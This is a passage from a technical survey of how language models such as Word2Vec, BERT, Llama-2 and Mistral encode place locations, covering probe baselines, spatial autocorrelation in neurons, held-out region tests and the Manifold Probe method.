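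The expected Pearson correlation between distances on the ground and distances in the model is 0.97, because nine in ten pairs of cities lie in different countries and the shuffling changes their distances by only about 47 km on average. The average distance along the road is 334 km. But a city's ten nearest neighbours in the model are now roughly a random draw from the 99 other cities in its country, so only about one in ten of them is expected to be among its ten nearest neighbours on the ground.

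Trustworthiness and continuity don't reveal the problem either. Both are about 0.94 here, because even when a place in the same country is badly misplaced, it ranks fairly high in a list of 999 places.

The example also shows why the baseline should shuffle cities only within their countries. This shuffle gives the overlap expected from a model that places countries correctly but has no structure within them, so only a higher score is evidence of finer structure. An overlap of 0.10 is ten times the chance level for 1,000 cities, so a researcher who compared it with a full shuffle would wrongly conclude that the model captures which cities are neighbours.

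### Word2Vec, BERT and GPT-2

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, by Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, is an early study in this area. They used 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants each, and 249 countries and territories. They put each name into three short sentences, such as "She moved to X", and averaged the activations of the name over the last four layers. They didn't need sentences for Word2Vec, which gives each word a fixed vector.

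The comparison of cities within and between countries uses average cosine similarities, not lists of neighbours. The last column below shows the ratio of the average cosine distance within countries to the average between countries, calculated from those similarities. A ratio of 1 would mean that cities in the same country are, on average, no closer together than cities in different countries.

| Model | Similarity within countries | Similarity between countries | Ratio of distances |
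|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| BERT-base | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| BERT-large | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

In every model, cities in the same country are more similar to each other than cities in different countries. The gap in similarity is 0.27 for Word2Vec and 0.12 for BERT-large, but much of this difference comes from the narrow cone described earlier, which pushes all the similarities in a transformer towards 1. After dividing the gap by the distances between cities in each model, BERT-large separates countries about as well as Word2Vec. These ratios are rough for GPT-2 and RoBERTa because the paper rounds their small distances to two decimals.

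Country labels alone would produce such a gap, so these averages are weak evidence about neighbourhoods. If they are taken over all pairs, countries with many cities also dominate them, because a country with 300 cities contributes 44,850 pairs and one with three cities only 3.

Cosine similarity in BERT may also depend on how common a name is. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021) reports that BERT-base's vocabulary contains the names of 39% of North American cities with more than 100,000 people and 27% of European ones, but less than 6% of those on other continents. It contains 2 of the 92 in Nigeria. BERT has to assemble the missing names from fragments. The paper also links the uneven coverage to differences in how widely the representations of country names spread as the context changes, which distort cosine comparisons between countries. Two cities could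 therefore look similar because both names are rare.

### Predicting shared borders

Liétard and colleagues also trained a small neural network with 100 hidden units to predict from two countries' representations whether the countries share a border. Its accuracy ranged from 81% for GPT-2 to 87% for BERT-large, with Word2Vec at 85%. Networks trained on randomly permuted labels scored about 50%.

This is weaker evidence for neighbourhoods than it seems, because a trained classifier can use any information that helps it separate the two groups. Only about 1% of the 30,876 pairs formed by the 249 countries and territories share a land border, but a control score near 50% implies that the data contained roughly equal numbers of bordering and non-bordering pairs. By a rough count, both countries are on the same continent in about 96% of bordering pairs and about 21% of random pairs. If the non-bordering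 pairs were sampled at random, a classifier that predicted a border whenever two countries shared a continent would be right about 87% of the time, as often as the best model in the study.

The classifier can also learn facts about single countries. An island state usually has no land borders, while China has many, so recognising one country in a pair helps predict whether the two share a border. This works even if the model does not place neighbours such as France and Spain close together.

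A check that involves no training rules out such shortcuts. A researcher could find the five countries nearest to France in the model and count how many border it. Finding the nearest countries requires no labels, so a high score could only come from the distances in the model. The score could still reflect shared language or history, but it would show that France and its neighbours are close together there.

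The study's coordinate probes suggest that these models did not capture fine neighbourhoods. The probes' average error was between 2,500 and 5,000 km, and even the lower figure is about the distance from London to Moscow. Liétard and colleagues describe the predictions as fairly accurate by continent but not precise. For cities, their nonlinear probe on Word2Vec reduced the error by 66.6% compared with a probe trained on shuffled coordinates, against 58.5% for BERT-large and 42.4% for GPT-2. Coordinates were later predicted much more accurately from Llama-2, but Barenholtz found that every representation tested, including Llama-2-7B, still ordered places poorly within their own country.

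Nobody appears to have published a neighbour-overlap score for place names in a language model from 2025 or 2026. *Tissot indicatrix for location encoders* (2026) compares neighbours in networks that turn coordinates, rather than names, into vectors. For each location, it draws 400 candidates from a disc of a chosen radius and compares the 40 nearest in the encoder with the 40 nearest on the ground, so the overlap expected by chance is 10%. The same design would suit language models well. If the disc fitted inside one country, country labels could not raise the score, and varying the radius would show at what scale the two sets of neighbours stop matching.

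### Spatial patterns in single neurons

Geographers have a different way to ask whether neighbours resemble each other. *Spatial autocorrelation* is the tendency of nearby places to have similar values of some quantity, such as rainfall or house prices. The usual measure is Moran's $I$:

$$I = \frac{N}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,(x_i - \bar{x})(x_j - \bar{x})}{\sum_{i} (x_i - \bar{x})^2} .$$

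Here $x_i$ is the value at place $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the average over all $N$ places, and $w_{ij}$ is 1 if places $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 if not. As Nguyen and Eisenstein explain, a place's neighbours can be all places within a certain distance or its $k$ nearest places. A positive $I$ means that neighbours tend to have similar values, and a negative $I$ means that they tend to differ. If there is no spatial pattern, the expected value of $I$ is $-1/(N-1)$, which is close to 0 when $N$ is large.

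For a language model, $x_i$ is one neuron's activation for place $i$. The measure needs no training on coordinates, but it is computed for one neuron at a time, whereas neighbour overlap uses the whole vector.

The statistic $I$ also can't distinguish a map from a set of country labels. Take six towns along a road, where each town neighbours the next. If a neuron's activations are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, it tracks position along the road, and $I$ is 0.6. If they are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the neuron only marks which of two countries a town is in, and $I$ is again 0.6.

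De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero applied Moran's $I$ to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a 2023 model, in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025, published as a book chapter in 2026). They used 6,294 places in the United Kingdom, 9,959 in Italy and 4,090 in New York, New Jersey, Connecticut and Pennsylvania, and computed $I$ separately for each of these three areas. For each place, they averaged the activations over all prompt tokens at an early, a middle and a late layer. Each layer has 4,096 of these activations, which they treat as neurons.

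Of the 12,288 neurons, 1,841 (14.98%) had a clear spatial pattern, meaning an $I$ of at least 0.3 and a p-value below 0.01. The prompts themselves produce some of this pattern. To distinguish places with the same name, each prompt also gave the country within the UK, the Italian province or the US state, as in "Liverpool, New York". Activations were averaged over the prompt, so these shared words affect every town's average. A neuron that responds only to the words "New York" would therefore have similar values across the state and a high $I$.

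De Sabbata and colleagues expected this effect, so they looked for patterns on a different scale from the names in the prompts. The values of one neuron in the early layer rose steadily from northern to southern Italy, although the prompts named only towns and provinces. A neuron in the middle layer had high values for East Anglia and the East Midlands and lower values for London, Birmingham, Liverpool and Manchester.

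The Italian gradient is good evidence that the model relates provinces to one another. It doesn't show that the towns inside a province are in order, because a neuron with one value per province could produce the same gradient. Subtracting each province's average before computing $I$ would test for order within provinces, but De Sabbata and colleagues do not report doing this.

Individual neurons also mixed unrelated regions. The one with the Italian gradient had its highest values for New York State and Northern Ireland, so it gives similar values to towns near Albany and towns near Belfast, and only other neurons can separate them. So even if many neurons have spatial patterns, a town's nearest neighbours in the full space may not be its nearest geographically.

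### Separating the mixed patterns

To separate what the neurons mix together, De Sabbata and colleagues trained a *sparse autoencoder* on the middle layer. This small network learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few *features* chosen from a much larger set. Each feature has its own direction in the space and is meant to stand for one thing. Their autoencoder had 32,768 features, of which at most 2,048 could be active for any one place.

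Only 67 features (0.2%) passed the same test for a spatial pattern, which De Sabbata and colleagues interpret as a sign that geographic information is sparse and diffuse. That percentage is misleading because 99.53% of the features were zero for every place. Only about 154 features were ever active, and the 67 make up more than 40% of these. With so few active features, the limit of 2,048 was never reached. The researchers call their results preliminary and say that the decomposition needs improvement.

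Some of the features were easier to interpret than the neurons. One was active across Wales, which the prompts named, much like the features for single US states that Modell found in Llama-2-7B. Another was active across southern Italy, which no prompt named, and had low values everywhere else. A third responded to large cities, including New York, London and Milan, so it groups places by size rather than location. But one feature still mixed separate regions. It was active in north-east Italy, especially around Venice, and in north-west England, especially around Liverpool. Both cities are historic ports, but so is Genoa, where the feature was not active.

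Moran's $I$ can also be artificially high for sparse autoencoder features, because most of their values are zero by design. *TopoLM* (2024), which uses Moran's $I$ on brain scans and on a language model with brain-like spatial organisation, warns against setting low values to zero before computing it, because the resulting patches of zeros raise the score.

A high score also doesn't show that the autoencoder has found meaningful features. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with a baseline whose decoder, the part that rebuilds the original vector, stayed frozen. On AlphaEarth's satellite representations, the median $I$ was 0.22 for one trained version and 0.21 for the baseline. If the original vectors already vary smoothly across the land, almost any way of splitting them up will give features with spatial patterns. For language models,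 the features are therefore best read as describing a pattern already in the activations, and the count of 67 as a result of one particular decomposition.

### Neighbourhoods within one city

Country and province labels don't distinguish places within a single city, so cities offer a harder test. In *A graph-based community detection approach for identifying the semantic neighbourhoods*, Shingleton, Bıçakçı and colleagues (2026) studied 40,346 descriptions of Airbnb properties in London. They converted each description into a vector with E5-Mistral-7B, a language model adapted to produce one vector per text.

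Their main method links each property both to its nearest properties on the ground and to those with the most similar descriptions, so its neighbourhoods are compact partly because it uses location as an input. For comparison, they sorted the properties into 61 clusters using only the vectors. When they mapped these clusters across London, they found what they call substantial spatial structure, although the clusters were less compact than the main method's neighbourhoods.

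They tested this structure only indirectly, by comparing the clusters with a census-based classification of small areas by social and economic character. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement was 0.143 for the text clusters and 0.177 for London's 33 boroughs. Combining clusters with boroughs raised it to 0.189, against 0.148 when they shuffled neighbourhood labels within each borough. This suggests that the vectors contain some information about location within boroughs. The comparison with shuffled labels is imperfect because those labels seem to come from the main method rather than from the text clusters.

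The study provides less evidence about place representations than about text. A host who writes "five minutes from Camden Town station" reveals the location, and neighbours are likely to mention the same station, park or market. The vectors could be close simply because the descriptions share these words.

*Emergent Spatio-Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2026), a preprint by four of the same researchers, partly addresses this objection. They removed explicit geographic references from the descriptions and could still locate properties approximately. But they used an added component that sharpens the spatial signal, so the result does not show how well the unmodified vectors would have done.

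Recent models seem to have little neighbourhood structure at this scale when they are not given a description. Chu and colleagues also clustered the activations of gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B before fine-tuning, and in all three models the clusters were scattered almost at random over the map of Los Angeles. But the prompts contained coordinates rather than names, and the digits of two nearby coordinates can look different as text. The models might do better with the names of streets and districts, which appear far more often in their training data.

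## Does the geometry come from the model or from the probe?

A probe could still produce a good world map from a model that encoded only which country each place is in, because the researcher supplies the coordinates when training the probe. Such a model would also place locations in the same country closer together than locations in different countries, as the models described above do. To distinguish it from a model with real spatial structure, researchers can keep whole regions out of the probe's training data or check how well much simpler information predicts the same coordinates.

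### Leaving out whole countries

If each country had only its own unrelated feature, a probe trained without France would learn nothing about France's feature and would put every French town at the average position of the training places. If the model instead arranged countries by geographic position, the probe could estimate where France is from what it had learned about other countries.

For each country, Gurnee and Tegmark trained a probe without that country's places and then used it to predict where those places are. They did the same for US states and New York City boroughs. The table shows the average proximity error for places in these areas, first with a random split and then with the area left out of the training data.

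| Model | Countries | US states | New York boroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.071 → 0.170 | 0.144 → 0.192 | 0.331 → 0.473 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.068 → 0.156 | 0.144 → 0.189 | 0.319 → 0.470 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.071 → 0.164 | 0.121 → 0.188 | 0.262 → 0.433 |

The error for countries more than doubles, but it stays far below the 0.5 that random predictions would give. That baseline is a little too easy to beat, because a probe can score below 0.5 without any information about the country. For Ghana, such a probe would predict the average position of the training places, which is somewhere in North Africa. This is roughly 2,700 km off, but only about 7% of the places in the set are in Africa, so very few predictions would land closer to Ghana's true position, and the proximity error would be below 0.1. By a rough estimate, predicting this average position for every country would give a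 mean error of about 0.35. The measured 0.16 to 0.17 is still clearly better, which is evidence against the model having only unrelated country features.

Larger models did not do consistently better on missing countries, although they had a higher R² on the ordinary split. For New York, the errors were close to 0.5 in all three models.

Gurnee and Tegmark also compared the predicted and true centres of each country left out of the probe's training data. The predicted centre lay in the right direction from the average of the training places, but not in the right position. They conclude that the model has spatial features of its own, and that the probe memorises how to convert the model's coordinates into latitude and longitude. That conversion would then be inaccurate for a country the probe was not trained on.

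They call this weak evidence, because a hierarchy of yes-or-no features could give the same result. Suppose a model marks each place with one feature for its country and another for its continent. A probe trained without Poland still learns from Germany, Italy and Sweden that European places lie at around 50° N, so it puts Polish towns near the centre of Europe, which is roughly the right direction from the world average but the wrong position. A probe trained without Greece would put Greek towns in almost the same spot. A stricter test would check whether Poland lands north of Greece when each is left out of the probe's training data.

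Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the model represents a place as a mixture of its nearest reference points at several scales, a structure they call a "discretized hierarchical mesh". Such a mesh would behave much like a set of regional labels if it had few reference points, and would approach a continuous map as their number grew.

### Probing the largest components

A probe on Llama-2-70B has 8,192 weights per coordinate, so it could memorise a lot. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also trained probes on only the largest principal components of the activations, which cut the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000. They scored these probes by R² and by the Spearman correlation between predicted and true coordinates.

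As they added components, the Spearman correlation rose much faster than R². They interpret this to mean that about a dozen components put places in roughly the right order, and that the probe needs the additional weights to convert that order into degrees.

The result is hard to explain with unrelated country features of equal strength, because the largest components would then mostly pick out the few countries with the most places in the dataset and leave the others mixed together. But features for continents or large regions could explain it, since there are only a few of them and each covers thousands of places, which would produce large components. These would be enough to order places roughly from south to north, while a good R² would require the many smaller components that identify single countries. So this test, like the one with missing countries, doesn't distinguish a continuous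 map from a hierarchy of regions.

### Word vectors without context

Barenholtz tested how well a probe can do on representations that hardly anyone would call a world model. For the same world places, he averaged the static embeddings of the words in each name and fitted the same kind of ridge regression. The R² was 0.56 for Word2Vec, 0.50 for GloVe and 0.59 for fastText.

This fits the results of *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, where linear probes for city coordinates reduced error about as much with Word2Vec (50%) as with BERT-base (45%) and BERT-large (56%).

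Averaged word vectors can't distinguish between places that share a name. Barenholtz therefore added vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate entity vector for the subject of each Wikipedia article. The table compares the representations on the 5,984 test places that have an entity vector. The within-country correlation measures how well the predictions order places within each country.

| Representation | R² (latitude / longitude) | Within-country correlation | Median error |
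|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| fastText, words averaged | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 3,038 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

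The entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B on R² and come within about 0.11 of Llama-2-7B. But their typical error is twice Pythia's and more than three times Llama's. R² depends on squared errors, so placing a few places on the wrong continent can lower it as much as moderate errors for many others. Pythia presumably makes some very large errors but is much more precise for most places.

The entity vectors also have two advantages over the language models. Each vector is already tied to a specific place, whereas a language model must infer the place from its name, and the vectors' training text is Wikipedia, the source of the dataset. Barenholtz treats the vectors as an existence proof that fixed word associations can support most of a probe's performance once the place is identified. Places without an entity vector are also harder to probe in the language models, with Llama's R² falling to 0.70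 for latitude and 0.71 for longitude on 695 of them.

To see what a probe could use in the static vectors, Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to a place name varies with longitude. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and western places to American universities such as Purdue and Baylor. Together, these words reveal a lot about where a place is, though none of them is a coordinate. Removing the directions spanned by country names from GloVe lowered the R² for latitude by 0.095, compared with 0.032 for matched random words. Most of the signal remained, so it does not depend only on associations with country names.

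Llama-2-7B clearly improves on static vectors. Its input embeddings, averaged over all the tokens of a name, give an R² of only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as static vectors. Most of the improvement to 0.88 must therefore come from the layers that process the name.

### How much the country explains

Barenholtz's country-mean baseline, which predicts the average coordinates of a place's true country, shows that R² tests little of the map. The baseline reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, so differences within countries account for only 4% and 3% of the variance.

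A predictor could even score well by giving each place the coordinates of another place picked at random from the same country. Its mean squared error would be twice the variance within countries, which gives an R² of about 0.92 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Both are higher than the 0.911 that Gurnee and Tegmark reported for Llama-2-70B.

Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama-2-7B's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country. This removes all detail within countries, but R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. It rose because the replacement corrects places that the probe had put in the wrong country, and those errors had lowered R² far more than the lost detail does.

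If probes rely heavily on country membership, they should be more accurate for countries that appear often in a model's training text. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested this with the Pythia models. The study counted country names in part of the Pythia training data and found that the probes' errors were smaller in countries named more often there. The correlation was mild, and it was not significant for the smallest model. Errors were also smaller in the north, where countries tend to be named more often, so the study only weakly supports the country explanation.

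The country-mean baseline shows that an R² near 0.9 on a world map is not enough to establish whether there is any order below the level of countries. It does not show that Llama encodes only countries, because the baseline is given the true country, whereas the model has to infer it.

### Order within countries

Barenholtz measured this order directly by subtracting each country's average from both the true and the predicted coordinates and correlating what remained. On a slightly larger test set of 6,690 places, the correlations for Llama-2-7B were 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Llama's predictions therefore account for about 12% of the variation in latitude within countries and 5% of the variation in longitude (the squares of its correlations).

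But these figures understate what the activations contain. A probe minimises its total error, and almost all of the variance is between countries, so it gives most weight to directions that separate countries. Some of those directions may also vary within a country for unrelated reasons, which would add noise to the probe's ordering of places within that country.

Barenholtz therefore subtracted the part of the activations that a linear formula can predict from a place's country, which was between a fifth and a quarter of their variance. He then trained a new probe on the rest. Its R² was close to zero, at 0.01 or less, but its within-country correlation rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. For Pythia-2.8B, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.49.

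The near-zero R² is consistent with the high correlations because variance within countries is only 4% of the total variance in latitude. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30% of that within-country variance, or about 1% of the total.

This is the best evidence so far that Llama-2-7B encodes more about a place's location than which country it is in. Some of this extra information is already present in word associations. When Barenholtz also removed what the static vectors could predict, Llama's correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing random directions with the same variance left them at 0.54 and 0.52.

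The correlations still don't establish a continuous map within countries. Many of the names include a state or province, and features that each represent one state would put places in a rough order across the United States. The calculation also combines all countries, so those with widely spread places, such as Russia and Canada, affect the result more than Belgium does. Removing state and province membership along with country membership would show whether any order remains at a finer scale.

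### Leaving out whole continents

In a harder version of the missing-country test, Barenholtz trained probes on four continents and used them to predict the locations of places on the fifth. He held out Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania in turn, and computed one R² from all the predictions together. For every representation, the probes did worse than always guessing the mean location of all the places.

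| Representation | R² for latitude | R² for longitude |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | −0.52 | −0.89 |
| Word2Vec | −0.40 | −0.94 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | −0.03 | −0.68 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.31 | −0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.22 | −0.64 |

With a random split of the same places, Llama-2-7B scored 0.89 on both coordinates, with median errors of 3° for latitude and 8° for longitude. When the Americas were left out of the training data, its median errors there were 26.6° for latitude and 152.5° for longitude.

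A probe with no information would also score below zero in this test, so negative scores don't mean that the probes learned something false. Such a probe would predict the mean of the four training continents, which is farther from the missing continent than the overall mean is. Without the Americas, for example, the remaining places have an average longitude of very roughly 55° E, about 140° away from a typical American place, which is close to the Llama probe's error. Based on the number of places on each continent and their approximate central positions, this constant prediction would score about −0.35 for latitude and −0.7 for longitude overall. The Llama probe scores slightly higher on both coordinates, so it transferred very little to an unfamiliar continent.

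The probe does much worse when a whole continent is missing from its training data than when a single country is. A hierarchy of regional features would produce this difference. When Poland is missing, the probe can still learn from Germany and Poland's other neighbours where places with typically European features lie. If all of Europe is missing, no training example links those features to a location.

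Poland also lies between countries in the training data, whereas the Americas contain nearly all of the far western longitudes, so the probe has to extend its formula to values it was not fitted to. If the model stored latitude and longitude along two fixed directions and the probe found them, a formula fitted on four continents would also work on the fifth. The failure is evidence against this simplest kind of map. It is weaker evidence against a map that bends, because a linear formula that works on one part of a curved surface can fail on another. The probe may also have missed a direction that works everywhere. With thousands of weights, it can fit four continents in many ways, and the training data don't distinguish the one that extends to the fifth.

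The two tests also use different scores. Europe has about 29% of the places in the dataset, so a probe that put a French town in the wrong part of Europe would usually have a proximity error of less than 0.3. A probe could therefore average 0.164 by finding little more than the right part of the world. R² is calculated from the squared size of such errors, and when all five continents are combined, the largest errors dominate the score.

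The size of the missing region also matters within Gurnee and Tegmark's results. New York has only five boroughs, so leaving one out is more like leaving out a continent than a country, and the error rose almost to chance. But the ordinary probes for New York were also poor, so size may not be the whole explanation.

Chu and colleagues also withheld parts of Los Angeles and London when they fine-tuned their models. Models that received coordinates as text best reproduced descriptions of locations in the training data, but models that received a continuous encoding of location did better in the withheld regions. Performance on the training locations was therefore a poor predictor of performance elsewhere. However, these models received coordinates, so the result is only weak evidence about place names.

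### How much the spelling reveals

The spelling of a place's name can sometimes indicate where the place is. Names ending in "-grad" or "-pur" are common in only a few parts of the world, and "Iowa's Dallas County" includes the state. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well spelling alone predicts the coordinates in Gurnee and Tegmark's three sets of places.

He counted every sequence of two to four characters in each name and trained several regressions on these counts, including nonlinear ones. He used the exact strings that Llama-2 had received and the original division into training and test places. The R² of the best regression, chosen on separate validation data, serves as a floor. A probe must score above it to show that the model adds something to the spelling. Garg then computed how much of the remaining room a probe fills:

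$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{spelling}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{spelling}}} .$$

| Places | Spelling alone (95% interval) | Llama-2-7B / 70B probe | $U$ for 7B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| United States | 0.46 (0.44–0.48) | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City | 0.33 (0.29–0.37) | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |

Spelling predicts locations on the world map at least as well as averaged word vectors do, though the two baselines are not strictly comparable because Garg allowed nonlinear regressions and Barenholtz used only linear ones. The Llama-2 probes still predict locations far better than spelling does, both for the world and for the United States.

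For New York, probes trained on activations do not beat the spelling baseline. The 7B probe does worse, and the 70B probe's score is within the baseline's uncertainty. Gurnee and Tegmark had taken the largest model's better result as a sign that language models could eventually form detailed maps of single cities. Garg points out that larger models might instead make better use of the borough names and numbers in the strings. The activations may still contain other information about New York. A researcher could test this by training one regression on spelling and activations together and checking whether it beats spelling alone.

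The values of $U$ are approximate. Garg could not estimate the best score achievable from a name, so he set it to 1, which makes $U$ too low if the true best score is lower. A better regression on spelling would raise the floor and reduce $U$.

Beating the spelling floor also isn't evidence against the country explanation. Godey and colleagues mention the Swiss town of Fully, whose name looks like an ordinary English word. A model can beat the spelling floor on this name just by linking it to Switzerland, without any information about where in Switzerland the town is.

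### What each side can conclude

Gurnee and Tegmark's results and the order Barenholtz found within countries are hard to reconcile with a model that has only unrelated country features. But they do not show that the model itself arranges places as they appear on the probe's accurate world map. All the results in this section would fit either a hierarchy of continents, countries and provinces or a continuous map that a single linear formula cannot decode across continents.

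Barenholtz's results support his argument that accurate decoding, even for places outside the training data, is not enough to establish an internal model of the world. But he does not claim that language models lack one, because Llama's advantage over static vectors could come from a more sophisticated encoding of the same associations or from something different in kind, and his comparisons can't fully separate the two. The largest model he tested was Llama-2-7B, and he notes that larger models may generalise better to missing continents. Gurnee and Tegmark's results for missing countries show little sign of this up to 70 billion parameters, but they did not test continents. Neither study includes a model released after 2023.

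Barenholtz suggests comparing any probe with static vectors on the same items, and asking whether the model's advantage is only finer sorting or a different type of structure. One could test this with places whose location differs from what their names and the words around them suggest. For a town with an English name in a Spanish-speaking region, for example, the location suggested by word associations could differ from the one on a map.

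## What kind of surface do place representations form?

The results for missing countries and continents fit both a hierarchy of regions and a continuous map that bends. A hierarchy would put places in separate clusters in activation space, with gaps at the borders, while a continuous map would form an unbroken sheet. Modell's 2026 paper introduces a probe that estimates the shape of the representation from coordinates and activations together. Other researchers have looked for such shapes without using coordinates.

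### Places as points on a surface

Modell writes φ for the map that gives every location $z$ its own activation vector. If φ is continuous, the vectors φ(z) form the representation manifold defined earlier.

The rectangle of coordinates around the mainland United States is closed and bounded, and no two places in it share a vector, so the map from the surface back to the coordinates is also continuous. Modell and colleagues therefore expect a representation to have the same connected parts, holes and branching points as the concept it represents. Their argument also covers concepts with separate values. If a model represents only which of 48 states a place is in, its "surface" is 48 separate points.

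Researchers can measure whether activations change gradually across the country or mainly in jumps at the borders. A finite list of places can't prove that the surface is continuous, because one can always draw a continuous surface through a finite number of points. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) admit that the word "manifold" is "partly hope". They use it for curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie, and leave open whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

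### Why a sheet can occupy many dimensions

*Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses a circle in three-dimensional space to distinguish three meanings of "dimension". The circle's *intrinsic dimension* is 1, because a point on it can only move forwards or backwards. Its *embedding dimension*, the dimension of the subspace it occupies, is 2, because the circle fits in a plane but not on a line. Its *ambient dimension* is 3, the dimension of the surrounding space. For places in Llama-2-7B, the ambient dimension is 4,096 and location has an intrinsic dimension of 2. The surface's embedding dimension could be anything from 2 to 4,096.

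The embedding dimension determines which functions of location a linear formula can read from the surface. Suppose a model held a perfectly flat map of the United States, with one direction for latitude and one for longitude. Any linear formula applied to this map increases steadily in one compass direction, so its highest value is at the edge of the country. No linear formula could be high in Kansas and low everywhere else. If the sheet also bulges into a third dimension around Kansas, a linear formula can use that dimension to single out the state. In general, linear formulas can read $d$ independent functions of location from a surface that occupies $d$ dimensions, not counting constants. Modell and colleagues suggest that networks bend their representations because this makes more functions available to the linear operations in the next layer.

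Two-dimensional plots can hide such bends. In Mistral 7B, the months of the year look like a flat ring when plotted on their first two principal components, but Modell and colleagues found that the ring also weaves through the third. Maps of probe predictions can also hide bends, because they show only the two directions the probe uses for latitude and longitude.

### Separating location from everything else

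Modell's method relies on the additive model described earlier, in which a representation is the sum of φ(z), which depends on location, and η(ξ), which depends on everything else. This model assumes that moving from Minnesota to Florida shifts the activations for a lake and for a town in the same way. Modell also assumes that z and ξ are statistically independent, so a place's location gives no information about its other properties.

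The second assumption matters because the method works with averages. The average activation of places at location $z$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid z] = \phi(z) + \mathbb{E}[\eta(\xi) \mid z] .$$

If location and the other properties are independent, the last term is the same everywhere and only shifts the whole surface. Otherwise, the term varies from place to place, and the method adds it to the surface.

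Independence fails for places. Spanish names are more common in New Mexico than in Maine, lakes are more common in Minnesota than in Arizona, and income varies by region. Some of the names in Gurnee and Tegmark's data also contain the state. The problem would be worse on a world map, because language and wealth often change at national borders.

Suppose a model stores whether a place name is Spanish but not where the place is, and that 40% of names in the southern half of a country are Spanish and none in the northern half. The average activation then differs between north and south, so the method finds a north–south feature. Its R² would be about 0.25, because most southern names, like all the northern ones, are not Spanish. A single property like this could therefore explain a spatial feature with a low R² but not one with an R² of 0.8, though many such properties together could explain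 more.

Not all of this is necessarily an error. A model may use Spanish names as evidence of location, in which case the association is part of how it represents where places are. But to separate location from these other attributes, a researcher could remove the part of the activations that can be predicted from the language of a place's name, the type of place and its income, then check how much of the surface remains. Modell does not report such a check.

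### How the Manifold Probe works

An ordinary linear probe has a fixed target, such as latitude, and learns which weights predict it from the activations. The *Manifold Probe* learns the target as well. It searches for the function of location $f(z)$ that a linear formula $w^\top x + b$ predicts best, by minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(f(z_i) - w^\top x_i - b\bigr)^2 + \lambda_w \|w\|_2^2 + \lambda_f J(f) .$$

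The first term is the squared error over the $n$ training places, the second is the ridge penalty on large weights, and the third is a penalty on functions that bend sharply. The function $f$ must have mean 0 and variance 1 over the training places. Without the variance condition, setting both $f$ and the weights to 0 would minimise the objective. Every prediction would then match $f$ exactly, but the solution would contain no information about the places.

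After the first function, the method finds a second that is orthogonal to it (uncorrelated with it across the places), then a third orthogonal to both, and so on. Requiring orthogonality prevents the method from finding the same function again.

To make the search manageable, Modell builds each function from a fixed set of simple ones:

$$f(z) = \beta_1 h_1(z) + \dots + \beta_m h_m(z) .$$

The $h_j$ are cubic B-splines, which are smooth bumps made from pieces of cubic polynomials. For the map of the United States, he multiplies bumps along one coordinate by bumps along the other, with 40 and 80 knots, the points where the pieces join. If the knots are evenly spaced, they are roughly 60 to 70 km apart, and there are about 3,200 bumps in total. With so many, the function could fit accidents of the training data, so the penalty

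$$J(f) = \int \bigl[f''(z)\bigr]^2 \, dz$$

adds up how much the function bends across the map. A function that rises at a constant rate has a penalty of 0.

One way to solve the problem is to alternate between two regressions. The method starts with a function of location and fits a ridge probe to it. It then replaces the function with a smoothed version of the probe's predictions, rescales this to a variance of 1, and repeats. Each round discards the parts of the function that the probe cannot predict from the activations. Modell shows that this procedure reaches the best solution under mild conditions, and he can use the data to choose the strength of both penalties at every step.

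There is also a direct solution for fixed penalties. For any given function, the best weights are the usual ridge solution, so one can substitute them and leave only the coefficients β unknown. Let $H$ hold the centred values of the bumps at each training place, let $A$ be the matrix that turns a function's values into the ridge probe's predictions, and let $S$ hold the bending penalty. The functions are then the solutions of

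$$\bigl(H^\top (I - A) H + \lambda_f S\bigr)\beta = \nu \, \tfrac{1}{n} H^\top H \, \beta$$

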